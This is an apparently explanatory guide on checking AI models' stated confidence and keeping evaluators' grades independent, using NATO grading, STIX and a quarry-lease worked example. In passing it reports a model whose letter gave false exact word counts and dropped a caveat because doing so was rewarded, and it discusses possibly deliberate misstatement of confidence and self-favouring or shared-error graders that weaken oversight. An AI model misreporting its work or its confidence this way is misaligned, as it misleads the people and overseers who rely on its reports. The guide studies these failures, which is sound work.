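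Training doesn't help with subjects it leaves out. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the average gap was 3 points on HotpotQA and 21 points on the other datasets. A test with 95% of its questions from HotpotQA and 5% from the other datasets would show an average gap of at most about 4 points, so the model would look well calibrated.

### Has any model misstated its confidence on purpose?

None of this research shows a model deliberately misstating its confidence. Showing that would require evidence that the model had a different estimate available and stated a false one because it gained something by doing so. A wrong figure could simply result from poor training.

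Models commonly state too much or too little confidence. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked recent models to name the author of a text. The Claude models understated their confidence, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average and was right 5% of the time. More worryingly, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four families were more confident in fabricated answers than in correct ones, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. This looks like lying, but it could also occur if confidence follows how plausible an answer sounds and the fabrications sounded plausible.

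A model's stated confidence can differ from the confidence reflected in its activations without the model being dishonest. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the gap to the model failing to use information it already contains. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models and found that cues about attitude in the prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to internal measures, which may mean that the models were simply following the cues.

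The letter with the false word counts comes closer. Before the letter, the model's reasoning included a caveat that its counts "may not be exact", but the letter gave exact numbers after the sentences and left out the caveat. In that setting, leaving it out earned a reward. But this is a single published example, and it involves word counts rather than a confidence figure.

A direct test would be to ask a model the same questions with and without a benefit for stating high confidence. If its stated confidence rose with the benefit while its answers and the reading from a probe of its activations stayed the same, simple miscalibration could not explain the change. The model might still only be following a cue in the prompt. Researchers could check this by, for example, seeing whether its stated confidence rose just as much when the prompt offered the benefit for any answer, regardless of confidence.

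## What makes an evaluator's grade independent of the system it grades?

Even after training, a system's confidence figures need checking against answers marked by someone else. An analyst who doubts a model's claim that Norvik Stone holds the lease on the quarry could ask a second model to grade it. If the second model approves, the grade comes from something other than the source, as doctrine requires, but it may add almost nothing, because the second model may have seen only the first model's reply or may have learned the same wrong name in training.

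A grade is useful only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong, even if the system states high confidence. Four conditions make this more likely, and an analyst can test for each.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The evaluator uses evidence that the system did not supply | Take away everything that came from the system and see what the evaluator has left |
| The evaluator makes different mistakes from the system | Have people mark a sample of the system's answers, then count how many of the wrong ones the evaluator passes |
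| The system's confident wording does not change the grade | Submit the same answer with "certainly", with "possibly" and with neither, and compare the grades |
| The evaluator gains nothing from a high grade | Find out who pays the evaluator, who chooses the cases and what happens after a low grade |

### Evidence that the system did not supply

Suppose the first model backs up its claim with an explanation and a reference to the land registry. A grader that reads only this reply can find some faults, such as a lease that began before the company existed. It will probably pass an invented lease whose details are consistent. To catch that, the grader has to check the registry.

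The system may also influence which evidence the evaluator sees. If it passes on three documents that name Norvik Stone but leaves out a fourth it found that names another company, an evaluator who reads only those three will probably agree with it. The evaluator can reduce this risk by running a separate search. He should also check where the documents came from, because a web page that repeats an AI system's answer is another case of the circular reporting that NATO warns about.

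A second model with no documents to consult can still grade answers using what it learned in training, but its grades are less useful if both models learned the same mistakes.

### Models that grade their own work

A model that grades its own answers risks repeating its mistakes and may also favor its own writing. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues showed that leading models could recognize their own text and favored it. According to the summary of their study in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), the bias was stronger where recognition was stronger, and additional training increased both.

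However, a model may favor its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early tests did not separate this explanation from bias. A model whose answers are always better than a much weaker model's should prefer its own every time.

Suppose a model compares 100 of its answers with another model's. People judge its answer better in 60 pairs and the other model's in 40. The model picks its own answer in 55 of the 60 and 16 of the 40, for a total of 71. Only those 16 choices can be unfair to the other model, and some of those pairs may be hard for anyone to judge. If an unrelated grader of similar ability also wrongly picks the first model's answer in 12 of the 40, favoritism may explain only four of the 71 choices.

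Using a different model as the grader may not remove the bias. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) cites research by Wataoka and colleagues suggesting that graders favor text similar to what they have learned to produce, whoever wrote it. The paper also describes a test in which a model graded feedback written by people, so it could not favor its own work. Human evaluators preferred one teaching assistant's feedback to another's, but the model ranked the two in the opposite order.

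### Mistakes that different models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time on average. They would have agreed a third of the time if each had picked one of the three wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

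Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

The comparison with chance has limits. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people who don't know the answer might also choose the same one. If an official answer is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will appear to share a mistake. But a tempting wrong option is still a problem when one model checks another, because the grader may approve it for the same reason the system chose it.

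*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether such similarities affect grades. Nine models, using only their own knowledge, graded 39 models' written answers to difficult questions. The 39 models had also answered the questions as multiple choice, so the grades could be compared with their real accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%.

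To measure how similar two models are, the researchers had to allow for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy match on 91% of questions, they are halfway between 82% and 100%, so their similarity is 0.5. The researchers' own measure refines this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each option.

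All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with correlations between similarity and score of 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a separate analysis of 130 models, the mistakes of models from different developers became more alike as accuracy rose. These correlations do not prove that similarity causes the higher scores, and the models studied date from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, the strongest models today may be worse at catching each other's mistakes than their accuracy suggests.

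### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A grader passes 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so it passes 760 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Of the 780 answers it passes, 97.4% are right.

Now suppose the grader shares half of the system's 200 mistakes. It passes those 100 wrong answers and 10% of the other 100, for a total of 110. Of the 870 answers it passes, 760 are right, or 87.4%. An analyst who expected one error in 39 approved answers would get about one in eight.

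| Grading arrangement | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share of passed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grader | 800 | 200 | 80.0% |
| One grader, no shared mistakes | 760 | 20 | 97.4% |
| One grader that shares half the mistakes | 760 | 110 | 87.4% |
| Two graders, no shared mistakes | 722 | 2 | 99.7% |
| Two graders that both share the same half | 722 | 101 | 87.7% |

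In the bottom two rows, an answer passes only if both graders pass it. A second grader that makes the same mistakes as the first barely helps, because both pass the same 100 wrong answers.

The grader's 10% pass rate for wrong answers might come from a test on another system, which would miss the mistakes the grader shares with this one. An evaluator should therefore measure the rate on wrong answers from the system being graded. If people mark 200 of this system's answers, they should find about 40 wrong ones. A grader that shares none of the system's mistakes would pass about four of the 40, while one that shares half would pass about 22, so even this small sample would show the difference. The system may also learn to predict the grader's mistakes if a developer uses the grader to train it.

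### Panels of graders

A panel of different models can provide less independent evidence than its size suggests, because the models' errors can be correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined ten model graders and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They estimate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent graders. The standard formula for averaging correlated measurements gives almost the same figure, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.46. By that formula, 100 graders with the same correlation would provide only as much information as 4.6 independent ones.

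In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored errors that graders share. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each grader's accuracy and find these shared errors.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single grader outperformed the whole panel because weaker graders with similar errors outvoted it. Verga and colleagues had earlier found that panels of smaller, diverse models beat a single large model on six datasets. A panel can help, but an analyst should compare it with its best member before paying for the rest.

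Changing the kind of grader may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a different kind of automated grader, and found that their errors were correlated too. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The cause cannot be determined from the paper's results. One possible cause is that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written instructions, in which case some of these "errors" would be reasonable readings.

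### The grader's own confidence

A grader can also state how confident it is in its grade, but this is another self-report. An analyst who accepts the confident grades and reviews only the others is relying on it. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, whether students' science answers met a stated requirement. The models answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared these ratings with the official marks. Students had written the answers, so no model was grading its own work.

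The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.6 percentage points. Average AUROC by dataset and model size ranged from 0.57 to 0.64, so confidence only weakly distinguished right grades from wrong ones. The best-calibrated model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a gap of 10 points and an AUROC of 0.67.

Suppose the analyst will accept grades without review only if no more than 5% of them are wrong. Even in the best runs, only 11% to 20% of the grades qualified, so people would have to review at least 800 of every 1,000. On the chemistry questions, which had long answers, fewer than 4% of the larger models' grades qualified on average, even with a limit of 10% wrong.

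The researchers still recommend using stated confidence, because it was better calibrated than token probabilities or agreement among five repeated grades. That is a good reason to choose it over those two methods, but the analyst needs grades that people have checked to find the right cutoff. Because 86% of the stated and token-based figures were above 0.8, a cutoff there would filter out few of them.

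### Confident wording

An evaluator's grade should not change just because the system sounds confident. Suppose the grader in the earlier example, when it shares no mistakes with the system, passes 10% of wrong answers in neutral wording but 25% when they begin with "I am certain that". It would then pass 50 of the 200 wrong answers instead of 20. If it still passed 760 right answers, the share of passed answers that were right would fall from 97.4% to 93.8%.

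Features of a text other than its content can affect its grade. Goel and colleagues cite studies in which model graders favored longer texts or options in certain positions, and note that people sometimes have the same biases. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels attributing text to the grader itself or to another model can also bias grades. These results make it plausible that confident wording affects grades too, but the studies did not test for this. An agency can measure the effect by changing only the confidence phrase, as in the test described in the table of conditions. If the grades change, the simplest remedy is to remove the phrase before grading.

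### How the FBI checked its informants

An evaluator may benefit from a high grade without being paid for it. FBI agents recruit informants and rely on them in their cases, so a field office has a reason to want its informants to pass a check. The Office of the Inspector General at the U.S. Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, examined these checks. Its *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of its Confidential Human Source Validation Processes* (2019) describes a review process that began as a pilot in 2017 and reached all 56 field offices in 2018.

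The field offices chose which informants to submit. A headquarters unit then searched databases and wrote a report, and a panel at the field office decided whether to keep the informant. Headquarters could agree or object. Between March 2017 and September 2018, the offices held 718 panels and dropped 39 informants. Headquarters agreed with the decision to keep the informant in all 679 other cases.

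The unit's former chief said he saw its role as supporting the field offices, not overseeing them. Several analysts said they had instructions to report facts without conclusions or recommendations. One analyst could suggest a polygraph test to the informant's handler by phone but could not put the suggestion in the report. Officials said field offices did not want negative information in the files, partly because it could come out in court and make an informant harder to use as a witness.

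If headquarters approves every informant that a field office wants to keep, its approval gives no reason to trust one informant more than another. The complete agreement does not prove that any of the 679 decisions was wrong, because the field offices may have submitted mostly informants with few problems. Some officials suspected that the offices held back the troublesome ones, but the auditors did not test this.

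A joint committee of FBI and Justice Department officials reviewed many of the informants who had served for more than five years, and it was much less likely to simply agree. In 33% of its 414 decisions between February 2016 and November 2018, it closed the file or added conditions, questions or recommendations. The two processes covered different groups of informants, so the figures do not show how many problems headquarters missed. The committee also had weaknesses. Two members made most of the decisions, and the reports they relied on examined only one year of an informant's file in depth and did not corroborate the informant's information.

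Independence also takes time and staff. The number of headquarters staff who checked informants fell from 213 in 2010 to 29 in 2019. The Inspector General recommended that headquarters assess the field offices' selections independently and that its staff write down their conclusions. An agency that grades AI systems could adopt both rules. It could also mix in some answers it knows to be wrong, to see whether the evaluator ever gives a low grade.

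### Developers that grade their own models

AI developers face a similar conflict of interest when they measure their own models. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development done by its model Claude. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises.

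*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. Claude studied how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader then rated the level of automation. Claude was therefore the subject of the measurement, the investigator and the grader.

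The work records are better evidence than Claude's opinion of itself, although Claude may have written some of them. It is more doubtful that a Claude grader makes different mistakes from the Claude that investigates. If Claude tends to overestimate its part in a task when it investigates, it may do the same when it grades. Even a small bias could matter because more than 90% of the work was rated either "leads" or one level below, "collaborates". A grader slightly too generous at the boundary between the two could raise the 26% figure considerably.

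It is less clear what Anthropic would gain from a high figure, which could advertise Claude's abilities but also increase public concern about how fast AI is advancing. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a coordinated slowdown. None of this shows that 26% is wrong. Outside raters could check the figure by grading a random sample of 300 tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. If the index gives each task equal weight and 26% is right, their result should usually fall within about five points of it.

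Outsiders have little to compare the figure with. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on this kind of automation as coming almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data, mainly tests of what models can do, may not reflect how companies use them. Outsiders therefore need information from the developer's own records, even if the developer should not be the only one to grade them.

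According to Raj, Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements, though this was still a plan in mid-September 2026. The evaluators' independence will depend on the terms of their work, including whether they can choose their own samples and publish conclusions the company dislikes. If Anthropic picked the tasks and approved the report, the evaluators' agreement would be little better than that of FBI headquarters.

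### When the evaluator knows less than the system

As AI systems improve, many evaluators will know less than the systems they grade. Kim and colleagues found that this distorts grades when the grader relies on its own answers. Each model they used as a grader underrated more accurate models, because it could not recognize right answers to questions it got wrong. It also overrated less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers it shared.

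Suppose a system gets 90 out of 100 questions right and its grader gets 80 right. Both are right on 75, only the system is right on 15, only the grader is right on five, and both are wrong on the other five, giving the same wrong answer on three of them. If the grader passes only answers that match its own, it will pass 78. Of these, 75 are right, or 96%, so its approvals are useful. But it rejects 22 answers, and 15 of those are right, so a rejection is a reason to look further rather than proof of an error.

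A less able grader can still be the better choice if its mistakes differ from the system's. Suppose one passes 85% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, but shares none of the system's mistakes. Out of 800 right and 200 wrong answers, it would pass 680 and 50, so 93.2% of the passed answers would be right, compared with 87.4% for the stronger grader that shared half the system's mistakes. But it would reject 120 right answers instead of 40, which means more work for whoever reviews them.

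An experiment by Goel and colleagues also suggests that smaller models can contain knowledge that larger ones lack. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%, and the gains were greater when the two models' mistakes differed more. The experiment tested training rather than grading, and its largest models had only nine billion parameters.

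Evidence can also make up for an evaluator having less ability than the system. A clerk who checks the land registry can correct a model that knows far more about property law than he does. An evaluator who keeps a record of a system's past answers can judge its reliability without being able to produce those answers himself.

This does not work when the evaluator cannot follow a long technical argument and no document or later event can settle the claim. He may be able to check some of the steps, or find an expert who can. If he can do neither, he should grade the claim's credibility 6, because he cannot judge whether it is true. If he gave it a 2 because the argument sounded expert, he would be grading the system's wording.

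## How can a report keep the system's confidence and the evaluator's grade apart?

A sound grade can still mislead readers if the report puts it in the same field as the system's own confidence figure. The following procedure keeps the two apart.

1. Record the claim, the stated confidence, the model version and the prompt.
2. Have an evaluator grade the claim against other evidence before he sees the stated confidence.
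3. Look up how often past answers with that confidence were right.
4. Combine the result with the other evidence to estimate the chance that the claim is true.
5. Enter the stated confidence, the estimate and the grade in separate fields, and name the evaluator.
6. Revise the grade and update the record when the truth is known.

In this example, a clerk asks a model who holds the lease on a quarry. The model answers "Norvik Stone" and states 96% confidence.

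### Recording the answer

The clerk writes the claim so that someone can later mark it right or wrong: "Norvik Stone held the lease on the quarry on October 1, 2026." Without the date, a later transfer of the lease would make it unclear how to mark the claim. She records the system's confidence as 96% rather than "high". She also saves the model's version and any documents it could search, since these help the evaluator work out where the claim came from.

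She needs the whole prompt, including the request for a confidence figure, because a track record applies only to the wording used to build it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), for example, requested the figure separately, after the model had answered. The request was for a whole number from 0 to 100, with 70 defined as "moderately confident".

### Grading without the figure

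The clerk gives the evaluator the claim and a list of the documents the model cited. She holds back the model's 96% confidence, any phrase such as "I am certain" and the model's explanation, because these can sway the evaluator without adding evidence. An electronic form can do the same by hiding the confidence field until the evaluator saves his grade.

The evaluator finds nothing in the file about the quarry's lease or about Norvik Stone, so he grades the information 6. He bases the letter on the system's record. The service has checked 1,000 of this model version's earlier answers about leases and company ownership, and 650 were right. He rules out D, which is for sources that have been unreliable more often than not, and chooses C. NATO's definitions contain no percentages, so another evaluator might choose differently. If the supplier had replaced the model last week, the right letter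 would be F, because the service would have no experience with the new version.

The form then reveals the 96%. The evaluator may change his grade after this point only if he can name new evidence.

### What the figure has meant in the past

The service also recorded the stated confidence for each of the 1,000 checked answers.

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
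| 95% or more | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| Below 95% | 330 | 270 | 55% |
| All answers | 650 | 350 | 65% |

With no other evidence, the chance that Norvik Stone holds the lease is therefore about 80%, although the model stated 96%. Because the group contains 400 answers, this estimate is accurate to within about four percentage points. The model's figure is still useful, because without it the service would have put the chance at 65%.

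The likelihood ratio measures how much a stated confidence of 95% or more raises the odds that an answer is right. The model gave that confidence for 320 of its 650 right answers (49.2%) and 80 of its 350 wrong ones (22.9%), so the ratio is 49.2 / 22.9, or 2.15. Without the stated confidence, the odds of a right answer are 650 to 350, or 1.86. Multiplying by 2.15 gives odds of 4 to 1, which is the same 80%.

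### Harder subjects

The ratio is useful when the starting chance is different. Suppose the clerk asks about mining leases in a neighboring country, where the model is right only 40% of the time. The starting odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 2.15 gives odds of 1.44, or a 59% chance of being right.

This works only if the ratio carries over to the new subject, and it may not, because models' confidence tends to change less than the difficulty of the questions. A model may still state 95% confidence in many of the extra answers it gets wrong.

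To test it, the service checks 200 answers on the harder subject. Suppose 80 are right and 120 are wrong. The service then counts how many in each group had a stated confidence of 95% or more. Here are two possible results.

| Result | Right answers at 95% or more | Wrong answers at 95% or more | Likelihood ratio | Share right at 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ratio carries over | 39 of 80 | 27 of 120 | 2.17 | 59% |
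| The ratio does not carry over | 39 of 80 | 58 of 120 | 1.01 | 40% |

In the bottom row, the model's figure adds nothing to the starting 40%. A sample of 200 will usually distinguish these two cases, but not 59% from 54%. Once the service has these 200 answers, it can use the result for the new subject directly instead of borrowing the ratio, and improve that result as it checks more answers.

### Adding other evidence

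Suppose the evaluator had found a trade directory that lists Norvik Stone as the quarry's operator. In past checks, such a listing turned up three times as often when a claim about a leaseholder was right as when it was wrong. The listing raises the starting odds from 1.86 to 5.57, or an 85% chance. If he then multiplies by 2.15 for the model's stated confidence, the odds rise to 12 and the chance to 92%.

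The second multiplication is valid only if the listing and the model's confidence are separate evidence. If the model read the directory, its 96% may just reflect the listing, and the evaluator would count the directory twice. When he cannot rule this out, he should stop at 85%. With a larger record, he could measure the two together by counting how often claims were right when there was a listing and the model's stated confidence was 95% or more.

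The listing could raise both the grade and the chance because the evaluator can compare it with the claim, while the model's 96% affects only the chance.

### What grade 1 requires

The 2003 NATO definitions that Dragos posted require information on the same subject from a different source before a claim can get a 1. The file in the example has none, so the claim cannot get one. If all 400 earlier answers at this confidence level had been right, the letter might rise to A and the chance to nearly 100%, but the number would still be 6.

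Asking the same model again, or another model that learned from the same web page, does not help. The effect of an independent document depends on what it contains and whether the model could have drawn on it.

| What the evaluator finds | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the lease or the company | 6 | There is no basis for comparison |
| Norvik Stone leases two other quarries nearby | 3 | The claim fits known behavior but lacks confirmation |
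| A public land registry extract naming Norvik Stone | 2 | The claim is probably true, but the model may have learned it from a copy of the registry |
| A confidential bank record of Norvik Stone paying rent for the quarry | 1 | The model had no access to the record, and its answer predates the payment |
| A current registry extract naming another company | 5 | The extract contradicts the claim |

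The registry extract may be better evidence of who holds the lease than the bank record, but it leads to a lower grade because the evaluator cannot guarantee that the model's claim is independent of the extract. In practice, the analyst would just cite the extract.

The bank record gets a 1 only if the model's answer was not based indirectly on the payment, for example through a news story about it. The date in the table rules out that possibility. The claim could still be wrong, for instance if Norvik Stone pays the rent for a subsidiary that holds the lease.

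### The finished entry

With an empty file, the entry for the example would look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Norvik Stone held the lease on the quarry on October 1, 2026 |
| System | Model name and version; full prompt attached; no access to search |
| System's stated confidence | 96% |
| Past accuracy at this level | 320 of 400 answers right, same version, prompt and type of question |
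| Estimated chance of being true | 80%, from past accuracy alone |
| Source reliability | C |
| Information credibility | 6 |
| Evaluator and basis | Name and date; searched the file and found nothing on the lease; graded before seeing the stated confidence |
| Status | Open; registry extract requested |

A reader can see from this entry that the 80% rests on the system's record and that nobody has confirmed the claim. If the fields contained only "96%" and "C6", they might take the high number as a reason to ignore the 6. Naming the evaluator lets readers ask him what he searched and lets the service later check how well he grades.

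### When the truth comes out

If the registry's extract arrives in November and shows that another company has held the lease since June, the evaluator adds a new grade of 5 with the date and the reason. He leaves the old 6 and the system's 96% unchanged.

The service then adds one wrong answer to the record. Of the 401 answers given with 95% confidence or more, 320 are now right, or 79.8%. One mistake should barely change the estimate, and it does not change it much here, because one in five of the earlier answers was also wrong. Repeated mistakes about the same district or kind of company would be a reason to start a separate record for that group.

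The service should record an answer as right or wrong only because a document or an event settled it. If it counted a claim as right because the evaluator had graded it 2, the record would measure how often the system agrees with the evaluator. The service can also check the evaluator by keeping his old grades. If claims he graded 2 prove true no more often than claims he graded 4, his grades do not help readers.

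### The confidence field in STIX

Organizations that share data about cyberattacks already exchange confidence figures in a standard format, STIX 2.1. In this standard, published by OASIS Open (2025), an item's confidence value is its creator's confidence in the item, from 0 to 100. The creator can be an organization, a system or a single copy of a software tool. A model that posted the lease claim itself could therefore put 96 in this field and comply with the standard.

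Only the creator may revise or withdraw the item. An evaluator who disagrees can attach an opinion, which STIX defines as a different party's assessment of whether the information is correct. The opinion uses a fixed scale of agreement and can include an explanation and its authors' names. This keeps the evaluator's view apart from the creator's, as the procedure requires. But someone who receives the item without the opinion will see only the 96. Analysts had the same problem before the Iraq war, when they read a fabricator's report without the notice about him.

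The standard's rules for displaying the value are less careful. Software that shows a confidence value on another scale must follow the standard's conversion tables, one of which covers NATO's numbers.

| STIX confidence value | Credibility grade that software displays |
|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 1, confirmed by other sources |
| 60 to 79 | 2, probably true |
| 40 to 59 | 3, possibly true |
| 20 to 39 | 4, doubtful |
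| 0 to 19 | 5, improbable |
| No value | 6, truth cannot be judged |

The model's confidence of 96 would appear as "confirmed by other sources" although no other source exists. The service's corrected estimate of 80% would appear the same way, so better calibration does not solve the problem. A claim with a stated confidence of 10% would appear as a 5, even if nothing in the file contradicted it.

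The figure can also change as it moves between programs. According to EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, the company's platform treats incoming values from 70 to 100 as "High" and exports "High" as 85. An item that arrives at 72, which corresponds to a NATO grade of 2, therefore leaves at 85, which corresponds to a 1, without any new evidence. The platform keeps the original number internally but does not use or export it, so the next recipient could not look up how often answers at 72 had been right.

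### Keeping the letter and the number separate

STIX has no standard field for source reliability. OpenCTI, a platform for managing this kind of data, adds one. OpenCTI's *Reliability and Confidence* explains that reliability is a property of the information's author, which can be an organization, a person or a system. The reliability scale uses NATO's letters by default, and the platform displays the rating next to the confidence level. In the documentation's example, an organization rates a provider B, and one of the organization's analysts rates the provider's report 2.

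OpenCTI combines credibility and confidence in one field from 0 to 100, because its developers judged that most teams lack the staff to use both reliability and credibility. The number works as a grade if a human analyst enters it after checking the item, but if an automated feed fills it in, it is the feed's rating of its own data, and the display doesn't show which kind it is.

Filigran's *Breaking change* explains that the company's OpenCTI platform used to replace an item with a new version if the new version's confidence was at least as high. A feed that gave its own data a confidence of 100 could therefore overwrite a record that the receiving organization trusted. Filigran responded by letting the receiver set a maximum confidence for each user and feed. In its example, an invented firm sets the default maximum for outside feeds at 50 and gives its senior analysts a maximum of 100.

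An agency could set such a limit for an AI system so that its claims could not replace an analyst's work, but the limit would not turn the system's figure into a grade. With a maximum of 50, stated confidences of 96% and 60% would both become 50, and the agency could no longer tell them apart. On the STIX conversion table, 50 also means "possibly true", but nothing in the example's file supports that grade.

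dogesec's *Representing Admiralty Codes in STIX Without Giving Up Interoperability* proposes a way to carry NATO's grades between programs ("Admiralty code" is another name for the system). OpenCTI exports the letter in a field of its own that other programs may not recognize. David Greenwood, who wrote the proposal, instead created a reusable label for each letter and each number, which users attach to STIX items. Twelve labels cover all 36 combinations, and a reader can search for every item from A or B sources whatever its number.

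For the lease claim, an agency could attach labels for C and 6 and keep the 96% in a separate field marked as the system's. It should not leave the 96 in the standard confidence field, because some programs would display a 1 next to the 6. Because the labels do not record who chose them, the agency should also publish the claim as a new item under its own name, link it to the model's original, and name the evaluator in an attached note.

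### How readers respond to a model's wording

Separate fields help only if readers use them, and confident wording can influence readers more than the evidence does. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* with 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and participants could not see the models' token probabilities.

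When the models explained their answers in their usual style, people generally overestimated the answers' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same answers, so the models contained useful information about their mistakes that people did not get from the explanations.

The researchers then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the token probabilities. Readers' confidence rose with each increase in stated certainty. It also rose with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations did not make readers better at spotting mistakes. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only the opening phrase and its answer.

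Readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the token probabilities. The researchers found this by reanalyzing existing responses, selecting those in which the two happened to match, such as answers with low token probability that began with "I am not sure". Because this was a reanalysis, it doesn't show that readers would do as well with a system that always matched its wording to its token probabilities. The models are also old, and the questions had short answers.

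Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39%. They could learn that an answer was doubtful but did not know the right one. A reader of the lease claim is in the same position, so the entry should list the registry as a source that could settle it.

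### What to display

More detail about uncertainty can have unwanted effects. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty figures. The other groups saw a single figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

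People who saw shaded words agreed with the model more often than those who saw no figures. People who saw a figure for each step did not agree more often, but they did fewer web searches and opened fewer of the links provided, perhaps because they relied on the figures instead of checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays differed in level of detail, design and how the researchers obtained the figures, so it is not certain which difference mattered.

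Even an accurate figure may not help readers decide which claims to accept. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites earlier research by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores made people's trust more appropriate but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right from wrong among answers with similar scores. The lease claim has this problem because it is one of 400 answers that all carry a figure of 95% or more, and 80 of those answers were wrong.

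An argument against the claim may help more. Palod and colleagues showed people a model's answers to exam problems that were too hard for them and asked whether each answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. According to the published accuracy figures, people who saw only an argument for the answer accepted about 58% of the wrong answers, while people who saw arguments for and against it accepted about 47%. Each group had only 25 people, so chance could explain much of the difference.

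These results suggest that a report should start with the evaluator's grade, the reason for it, and a link to the evidence or a note on where to look for it. The strongest reason for doubt should come next. "Of 400 similar answers, 320 were right" is more informative than "96% confident", and many readers need only the first figure, as long as the record keeps both. If the report also shows the 96%, it should label that number as the system's own.

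None of the three experiments tested this layout, so an agency should try it on its own readers. It could show two groups the same claims, some of them false, in different layouts and count how many false claims each group accepts. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that measuring a model's calibration is often not enough to reveal whether people will rely on it too much.

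### When there are too many claims to check

A model can produce claims much faster than people can grade them. Suppose it makes 10,000 claims a month, 4,000 of them with at least 95% confidence, and the service has time to check 200. If the service checks only low-confidence claims, it will learn nothing new about how often the high-confidence ones are correct. Checking only the claims that analysts question will make the system look less accurate than it is.

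A better plan is to choose 100 claims at random from each group. If 80 of the first 100 and 55 of the second 100 are right, the service should weight each group's accuracy by its share of all claims, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 55%, or 65%. A simple average would give 67.5%, which is wrong because the groups differ in size. The likelihood ratio needs the same weighting, which changes it from 1.93 on the raw counts to 2.15. Analysts should also check any claim on which a decision depends, but keep those results out of the random sample.

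Software can do some of the first checks. *HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026) describes a tool that splits a model's answer into separate claims, looks for each one in a set of reference documents, and marks it as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. An evaluator could start with the contradicted claims. In tests on random batches of 100 examples, the tool was 11% to 21% better than a language model alone at detecting false answers. Adams and Banerjee work for the company that developed the tool. Their test also supplied the relevant reference passage for each question, and an agency's files may not contain such a passage.

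A claim marked "supported" may also lack confirmation from any other source, because the tool can check the model's answer against the same documents the model used to write it. If the model copied a leaseholder's name from one of them, the tool would find the name there and mark the claim as supported, which would show only that the model copied the name correctly.

### Urgent reports

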